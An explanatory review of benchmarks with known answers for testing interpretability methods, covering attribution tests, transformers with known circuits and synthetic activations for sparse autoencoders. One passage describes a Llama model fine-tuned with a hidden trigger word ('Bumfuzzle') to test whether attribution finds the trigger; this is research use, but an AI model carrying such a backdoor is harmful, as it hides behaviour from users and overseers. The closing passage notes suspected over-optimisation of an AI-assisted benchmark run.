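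The researchers also tried to confirm that the network uses the target. An object's colour is visible only on the object, so a network that answers colour questions correctly must use that object. When the researchers tuned and scored the methods on colour questions alone, the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, so they inferred that the network uses the target for the other questions too. This inference seems reasonable, although it again relies on heatmaps. Integrated gradients put more than 90% of its attribution on objects, but only 71% on the target. The roughly one fifth that fell on other objects may be an error, or the network may use neighbouring objects, since its design compares pairs of places in the image.

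### Removing a part and measuring the effect

A more direct check is to change the image and see how the network responds. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) introduced BAM, a dataset of objects pasted onto pictures of scenes, and trained a network to name the scene. Accuracy rose when they removed the objects. Among the images that the network classified correctly, its confidence rose in 86.7% and stayed about the same in the others. The objects therefore matter less to this network than the parts of the scene they cover, so an attribution method should assign less importance to an object than to the same patch of scene without it.

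This test requires only a comparison between two images, not an exact value for the correct attribution. However, if removing an object raises the network's confidence, the object does influence the network, so a method that shows the size of an influence but not its direction could be right to mark it.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) applies the same idea to the parts of an object. The researchers designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings for cartoon birds, and randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 combinations as species. To estimate the beak's true importance to a network, they can render any bird again without its beak and record how far the network's score for the species falls.

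Removing parts from an ordinary photograph creates an image unlike any the network was trained on, so its output may change simply because the image is unfamiliar. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly removing parts from half of the training images. If several species fit the parts that remain, all of them count as correct.

They score three properties from 0 to 1. Completeness is high when an explanation marks the parts that the network needs and leaves out the others. Contrastivity is high when explanations for two different species mark the parts that belong to each. Correctness compares the order of the parts:

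correctness = ½ + ½ · (rank correlation between attributed and measured importance)

A method with no idea of the order scores about 0.5. The table shows some of the 24 combinations of network and method.

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | its own built-in heatmap | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
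| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

BagNet had the best average. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, which suits a heatmap. Grad-CAM ranked near the bottom in CLEVR-XAI, but here it was the best method on VGG16 and mediocre on ResNet-50, so a ranking from one network on one benchmark is not enough to choose a method.

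ProtoPNet explains a prediction by pairing a patch of the image with a similar patch from the training images. Of 1,000 such pairs, only 510 showed the same body part in both patches.

Nearly every method was weakest on correctness. Even the best score, 0.79 for RISE (which hides random regions and records the output), corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. The methods can often find the parts that matter but can't reliably rank them by importance.

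The measure of importance may itself be partly at fault. Suppose a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail. Removing just one of them doesn't change the prediction, so both get a measured importance of zero, even though removing both would ruin the prediction. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a model that treats each part separately, which real networks don't necessarily do.

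### Writing the model by hand

The tabular tests in XAI-Units pair small datasets with neural networks whose weights are set by hand, so the researchers know how each network works. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test. The researchers argue that correct answers derived from data can be trusted only when the model is fixed, because many different models fit the same data.

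One test uses features that cancel the effect of others. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Suppose a network computes max(0, x − 100c), where c is 1 when x is cancelled and 0 otherwise. For x = 3 and c = 1, the output is 0. If c were 0, the output would be 3, so the benchmark's rule gives x an attribution of 3 and c an attribution of −3.

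A small change in x or c leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient × input assigns zero to both features. Integrated gradients also assigns zero to both, because the network's output on the straight path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) is max(0, 3t − 100t), which is always zero. Shapley value sampling adds the features one at a time in different orders and averages the changes. The output reaches 3 whenever x is added first, so this method assigns 1.5 to x and −1.5 to c.

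The table shows the mean squared error of several methods on the handwritten networks.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
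| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |

All the methods here handle a weighted sum. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear model around the input, so they have trouble when the network is far from linear.

The poor results in the column for interacting features are weaker evidence against the explanation methods than they appear. Suppose the weight on x is 1 when c = 0 and 2 when c = 1. For x = 3 and c = 1, the output is 6, and the benchmark's rule assigns all 6 to x. An exact Shapley calculation assigns 4.5 to x and 1.5 to c, because changing c from 0 to 1 doubles the weight. Both answers are valid, because even in a fully known network the "true" attribution depends on a convention for dividing a joint effect. The benchmark nevertheless counts the Shapley answer as an error.

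Another test covers features for which zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues write that such a feature should ideally get a nonzero attribution. But their formula compares the feature's value with a baseline of zero, so the ground-truth attribution for a feature at zero is always zero.

The clearest success was finding a software fault. One handwritten classifier has inputs that add the same amount to every class score and so can't affect its prediction. DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, should assign them no importance, but the version in the widely used library Captum had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. The network is unrealistic, but that doesn't matter for this kind of check.

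But handwritten networks can exaggerate a method's weakness. When the researchers instead trained an ordinary network on the data with cancelling features, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish.

They also fine-tuned a small Llama language model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". Removing one word at a time and recording the effect put only 8% of the attribution on the trigger word. In a second version, trained harder, the same method put 100% on the trigger word, while integrated gradients put only 4% on it. Both versions respond to the trigger every time, but the second is badly damaged. It solves only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for the original model.

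### Transformers with a known circuit

Other interpretability methods search a model for a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. To test these methods, researchers need models whose circuits they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models.

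For example, a program might compute the fraction of letters so far that are x. It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks. Researchers know which component of the compiled transformer does the marking and which does the averaging, so they can check whether an explanation method finds both. They can also test their understanding of part of a trained model by replacing that part with a compiled one. The Tracr paper says that nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model this way.

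Compiled transformers are also unusual because most of their weights are zero and they don't use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore keep the circuits but train new weights in *InterpBench*. The benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

The training method needs a causal diagram of the program and a list that assigns each of its steps to a component of the new transformer. It also needs pairs of inputs. For "x a x a" the correct final answer is 0.5, and for "x x x a" it is 0.75. Training repeats three steps:

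1. Pick a step in the diagram, such as the marking. Run the diagram and the transformer on the first input, but replace the result of that step with its result for the second input. The diagram now gives 0.75, and the transformer pays a penalty if it gives anything else.
2. Pick a component that the diagram doesn't use, and replace its activations with those for the second input. The answer should stay at 0.5, and the transformer pays a penalty for any change.
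3. Run the transformer on the first input without interference, and penalise a wrong answer.

Each of the 16 main models is trained until it passes the first two kinds of test every time on held-out inputs. An older method had only the first and third steps. When the researchers left out the second step, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

They then ran five circuit-finding methods on these 16 models. ACDC tries removing connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. The table compares ACDC with each of the other four. A chance of 0.5 would mean neither method tends to score higher.

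| Method | How it selects the circuit | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, by component | learns which components to switch off | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | learns which connections to switch off | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Edge attribution patching | estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| The same with integrated gradients | averages gradients along a path | 0.56 | 0.099 |

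An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, couldn't establish whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. On InterpBench, the component version of subnetwork probing is clearly worse than ACDC. The researchers also call ACDC substantially better than the connection version, but 0.54 is close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so any advantage is small. They write that the last method is as good as ACDC, but a p-value of 0.099 from 16 models means only that the test didn't detect a difference.

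### How much like ordinary models are they?

A transformer forced to follow a diagram may not resemble one trained ordinarily. Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that theirs do. On one task, they compared the distribution of weights in one layer of their model and of a compiled model with that of an ordinarily trained transformer. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 for their model and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also used ACDC to prune models at various thresholds and recorded the accuracy that remained. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the accuracies of ordinary models was 0.80 for their models and 0.57 for compiled ones.

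This shows that the new models are more realistic than Tracr's, which are not very realistic themselves. However, two networks can have similar weights overall and compute quite different things. All of these models are also tiny and do only one task, so they have too few features to test sparse autoencoders on, for instance.

The circuit isn't perfectly known either. Training ensures that swapping the activations of a single component outside the circuit has almost no effect. But setting some of these components to zero, one at a time, had a large effect. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the outside components with their averages at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They point out that such drastic changes can disrupt any model. When training the 69 models they added later, they swapped the activations of random groups of outside components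 so that one component couldn't compensate for another.

They answer the objection by arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit in such a small, simple model won't give faithful results in a large one. This argument is mostly persuasive, but researchers should explain a failure on a known circuit before dropping the method. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. The small gradients could explain why plain edge attribution patching did so badly, and they might not occur in an ordinary model.

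The alternative to building circuits is to use ones that people have found by hand in trained models, but these may leave out important components. One such circuit, in the language model GPT-2 small, describes how the model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of one component at a time and found that some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. Swapping the activations of one component that the original analysis hadn't studied changed the output 99.9% of the time.

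### A test that a word filter can pass

A known answer is of little use for testing an explanation method if a trivial method also finds it. One example comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset of real professional biographies in which researchers can create a distribution shift by choosing which biographies to train on. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of a small language model to tell nurses from professors, using a selection of biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 93% for one trained on balanced data.

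SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. A person looks through the features that influence the classifier most and switches off those that concern gender. With some further training, this raised accuracy to 93%.

Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training works about as well as SHIFT. A classifier trained on the biased selection without these words reached 93.7% accuracy when it used the language model's first layer, and 86.5% when it used the layer that Marks and colleagues used. Most of SHIFT's benefit seems to come from single words. In a replication without further training, switching off 55 features gave 88.5% accuracy, and switching off only the ten closest to the input words gave 85.6%.

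SHIFT may still be a good method, because a person who inspects features might discover a problem that nobody had suspected. Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, just as the greyscale baseline for Coloured MNIST requires knowing about colour. This test cannot measure that advantage of SHIFT. A better test would use a property that no list of words can remove, such as whether an answer is correct or merely flatters the user.

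Missing baselines are still a common fault, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models. The survey recommends comparing a new method with random directions in a model's activations, single neurons and, where labels exist, simple trained classifiers.

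## Testing sparse autoencoders on activations with known features

The small transformers in InterpBench have known circuits but too few features to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on. Large language models have enough features, but nobody knows what they are, because training leaves no record of what a direction in a model's activations represents. People can label a text as French, but the label doesn't show whether the model stores "French" as one feature, several narrower ones, or only part of a broader one.

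Researchers generate synthetic activations so that they know the true features. They choose a direction for each feature, then create each activation by randomly selecting which features fire and adding up their directions. They train an SAE on only these sums and compare the directions it learns with the ones they chose.

### Three features in two dimensions

An artificial activation a is a list of numbers with the formula

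a = c₁·d₁ + c₂·d₂ + … + c_N·d_N + b

Here dᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of feature i. The strength cᵢ is zero when the feature doesn't fire and positive when it does, and b is a constant offset. The formula relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model stores each concept as a direction. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and the features are in superposition.

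Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart and no offset:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 fires, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so setting negative values to zero recovers the strengths exactly. If features 1 and 2 both fire with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the projections are 1, 1 and −2. Setting negative values to zero then identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If all three fire equally, they cancel out and the activation is the same as if none had fired.

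Superposition therefore works only when few features fire at once. Strengths of (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) also give the same activation, so reconstructing it perfectly doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right strengths. It needs a reason to prefer the sparser answer, which the standard SAE gets from its loss:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

loss = |a − â|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

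The encoder (first line) computes the latents f, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The decoder (second line) rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, which are the columns of W_dec. The last term of the loss, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latents. In the example, it is 2λ for (2, 0, 0) and 5λ for (3, 1, 1).

The penalty also makes correct latents too weak. For a lone feature of strength 2, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE does best by reporting 1.8. Several newer designs control the number of active latents more directly:

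- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps k on average but lets the number vary between inputs.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets it to zero below that.
- Matryoshka SAEs have to reconstruct the activation from a small first group of latents alone, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This encourages them to put general concepts first.
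- Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction fits the activation best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

Matching Pursuit can estimate feature strengths more accurately than the simple projection, though this ability also has a drawback. When features 1 and 2 both fire with strength 2, four steps of Matching Pursuit with the true directions give strengths of 1.75 and 1.875, while the simple projection gives 1 and 1.

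### The first toy experiments

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced small artificial models, which they called toy models, for studying superposition. The same year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at the AI company Conjecture tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could recover features in superposition. They built synthetic activations from twice as many random directions as dimensions and trained a one-layer SAE on them with an L1 penalty.

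They measured recovery by the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which is the cosine of the angle between each planted feature and the nearest learned direction, averaged over the planted features. A perfect match gives 1. With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered the features almost completely. Penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked, and so did SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as planted features.

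This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the activations well without finding the features. That did happen when the penalty was too low. They also trained SAEs on a small language model, but the results looked different enough from the toy results that they wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions.

Conjecture's data had some realistic properties: some features fired more often than others, and their firing was correlated. But it had no feature hierarchy, such as a "golden retriever" feature that fires only when a "dog" feature does. The successful SAEs also had at least as many latents as the data had features, while an SAE for a language model probably has far fewer latents than the model has features. Later researchers mostly built a new small dataset for each paper, which made their results hard to compare.

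### SynthSAEBench

To give the field a common and more realistic test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They published the benchmark in February 2026 and revised the paper in July. A program produces each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a bell-curve number for every feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature is a candidate to fire if its number exceeds a threshold, which is 0.25 for a feature that should fire 40% of the time and 3.29 for one that should fire 0.05% of the time.
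2. It gives each candidate a random strength, averaging 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
3. It applies the hierarchy. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. If several children of one parent are candidates, the program keeps one at random, because an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results, plus a constant offset.

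The firing rates follow a power law between those two extremes, so a few features are common and most are rare. About 34 features fire at a time. The hierarchy has 128 roots, each with 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so it contains 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features are outside the hierarchy.

For N random directions in D dimensions, the largest overlap between one direction and any other is roughly √(2 ln N / D), or 0.16 here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso omit the 2 from this formula, which would give 0.11, but they report a measured value of 0.15. A typical feature is therefore about 81 degrees from its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a language model with about 2,000 dimensions would overlap about as much.

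The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, so it can't have one for every feature. Training it takes 15 to 20 minutes on one powerful graphics processor. Its L0, the average number of latents active at a time, should be about 25, because about 25 of the 4,096 most common features fire in a typical activation.

Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different planted feature, choosing the pairs to make the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the absolute cosines. Unlike MMCS, it can't count one latent for two features. The F1 score ignores the strengths and asks whether a latent fires at the right times:

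F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a latent fires on 100 activations, and its feature is present in 80 of those and in 160 activations overall, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.62. Another score, uniqueness, falls when several latents match the same feature. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page lists average scores over five seeds at an L0 of 25.

| SAE design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
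|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Matching Pursuit reconstructs the activations best but has the worst F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso embedded the same number of features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. The feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. This is probably because, when many directions overlap, a flexible encoder can nearly always find some combination of latents that fits what is left of the activation, whether or not those features fired. A simple encoder can't exploit these accidental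 overlaps as much. Researchers can't run this experiment on a language model because they can't set the overlap or compare the latents with known features.

A simple classifier trained with labels for each feature reached an average F1 of 0.974, far higher than any SAE's. The activations therefore contain the information that the SAEs miss.

Matryoshka's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. At an L0 of 20, its F1 advantage over BatchTopK shrinks from 0.148 to 0.042, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC (0.753 against 0.746). The benchmark's layout may also favour Matryoshka. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that the 4,096 most common features all belong to the hierarchy. The first three groups in the Matryoshka SAEs contain 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, matching the numbers of roots, children and grandchildren. These exact sizes don't fully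 explain the lead, because Matryoshka SAEs also did best with a deeper hierarchy that had only two children per parent. But none of the reported variations removes the hierarchy entirely.

### Is it a lower-bound test?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. They argue that a design that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work on a language model, where features may only roughly be directions. Every design makes mistakes on the benchmark, even though its features are perfectly linear. This weakens the argument, sometimes made in defence of SAEs, that they perform poorly on language models because the models don't store concepts as directions.

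The argument assumes that the artificial activations are easier than real ones in every way that matters, not only in being linear. Real features might have a looser hierarchy or strengths that vary more. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary much more, the standard L1 design went from the worst MCC to the best. A failure on the default settings is a reason to doubt a design, but researchers shouldn't rule it out until they know which setting caused the failure.

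They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, correlations or depth of hierarchy to use. Some concepts may also need a curved surface, instead of a single direction, to represent them. They present the benchmark as a quick way to develop and diagnose designs before testing them on language models.

Success proves even less, because it can depend on the details of the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) embedded 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, where the formula above gives an overlap of about 0.4. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, and an average of 20 features fired at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting matches with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

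When features fired at more realistic rates, from about 1 in 300,000 activations to 1 in 16, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and found almost only the most common features. Missing the rare features is partly expected, because a feature that fires once in 300,000 activations contributes almost nothing to the average error.

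### Behaviours that also occur in language models

As evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five results that earlier studies, some of them by Chanin, had found with SAEs on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but mediocre reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction but poor latents.
- SAE latents are worse at detecting a concept than a classifier trained with labels.
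- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The first two patterns are the most informative, because on a simpler dataset the same design could easily have ranked first on both reconstruction and recovery. The precision-recall trade-off is weak evidence, since almost any detector that fires more often catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on their benchmark transfers to language models. That conclusion is too strong, because they knew these patterns when they designed the benchmark and didn't test a new prediction.

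### Supervised dictionaries as a standard

Researchers can instead keep the real model and build the best possible answer for one narrow task. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. For example, the right way to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" is "Mary". From the known circuit, they could tell that the properties of a sentence that matter are the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and the order of the two names.

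They computed a direction for each value of each property from labelled sentences:

u(Mary) = average activation when "Mary" is the answer − average activation over all sentences

To change the answer from Mary to John inside the model, they subtract u(Mary) from the activation and add u(John). If the direction is right, the model should predict the same next word as when it receives the activation from a sentence whose answer is John.

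For an SAE, an algorithm removes one latent and adds another, choosing the pair that brings the activation closest to the target, so an SAE can succeed without having one latent per name. They also record how much of the activation the edit replaces, because an SAE with a separate latent for every whole sentence could pass by replacing the entire activation.

Standard SAEs trained on these sentences reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but they were much worse for editing than the supervised directions. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. Two newer designs, Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised directions. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random values also did much worse, so SAEs do learn something useful for this task from training.

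The supervised directions are only a stand-in for ground truth, because people chose the properties and the model may use others. The sentences all follow a template, and each new task needs new analysis. SynthSAEBench covers thousands of features at once without that analysis, but only the approach of Makelov and colleagues can show that changing a feature changes what a real model does.

### Noise in SAEBench

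For broader comparisons on language models, researchers mostly use *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which has eight evaluations and includes results for more than 200 SAEs. Since the true features are unknown, the scores are indirect. Sparse probing, for example, measures how well a classifier can detect a concept such as a profession from only a few latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) builds on SHIFT and measures how much switching off the latents most associated with, say, gender reduces a classifier's bias.

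Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, ran its evaluations five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, so any difference between the runs is noise. The last column shows the smallest score difference between two SAEs, each evaluated once, that is reliable at the 95% level.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
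| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one profession leaves detection of the others intact. At this setting, the scores of two SAEs must differ by almost as much as the average score for the difference to be reliable.

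Training adds more randomness. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, and on several scores, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored highest for each seed. On SynthSAEBench, F1 varies by less than 0.005 between separately trained SAEs of the same design, so researchers can detect small improvements with far fewer runs.

A score with low noise can still be invalid, so Chanin built artificial versions of three of the tests and applied them to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. Sparse probing did reasonably well. Its rank correlations with MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 when the concept depended only on features the SAE could be expected to learn. But it did not separate good SAEs well. With 16 latents, nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

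SCR did a poor job of ranking SAEs. With 10 latents turned off, an SAE with the exact planted features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 turned off, SCR's correlation with MCC was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. Scores on both also fell during training on the real model when many latents were turned off.

These conclusions also depend on the artificial data. Among trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with MCC at the usual setting was 0.90 on one variant of SynthSAEBench and −0.10 on another. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show the risk of judging a score on a single synthetic model.

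### Do the two kinds of test rank designs alike?

None of these papers trains the same designs on both synthetic activations and a language model's activations and then compares the two rankings, which would directly test whether they agree. The best indirect evidence of agreement is Matryoshka's success on both SynthSAEBench and SAEBench, but Chanin's later audit weakens this evidence by showing that some SAEBench scores are unreliable.

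Korznikov and colleagues report evidence against agreement. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions that kept some parts random. The causal editing score in the table measures whether swapping latents can, for example, change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken there.

| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
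|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder directions random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The differences in probing and editing are surprisingly small, but the directions in the second row are only partly random. Each can move until its cosine with its starting direction falls to 0.8, at which point it can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to the start. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with that feature. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the maximum cosine with such a feature to 0.31, probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. With fully random directions, editing was clearly worse.

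Partly random versions of TopK SAEs also stayed competitive. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's lead on synthetic data doesn't transfer to language models. This conflicts with their main argument, because if the scores can't be used to tell whether an SAE has found the true features, they also can't show that TopK failed to find them. TopK's good results in the editing test by Makelov and colleagues suggest that some of its advantage may be real, at least for SAEs trained on one task.

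The ranking of sparse autoencoder designs can depend on the test set-up as well as the designs, even when the synthetic features are the same. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last with an MMCS of 0.309 at an L0 of 20, behind BatchTopK (0.322), JumpReLU (0.441) and TopK (0.644). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, though they didn't test TopK. The two teams used different scores and settings. They probably also used different numbers of latents, because if MMCS averages over all 16,384 features, 4,096 latents couldn't reach the 0.825 that TopK scored at an L0 of 100.

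Researchers can also fit their designs too closely to a popular benchmark. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the makers of SynthSAEBench describes asking Anthropic's Claude to improve SAEs on the benchmark overnight. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95, partly because of an algorithm Claude found in a 2010 paper. The author suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for this one synthetic model. When the post appeared, nobody had verified the improvements on a language model, and the author planned to test them first on synthetic models with other correlations and firing rates.
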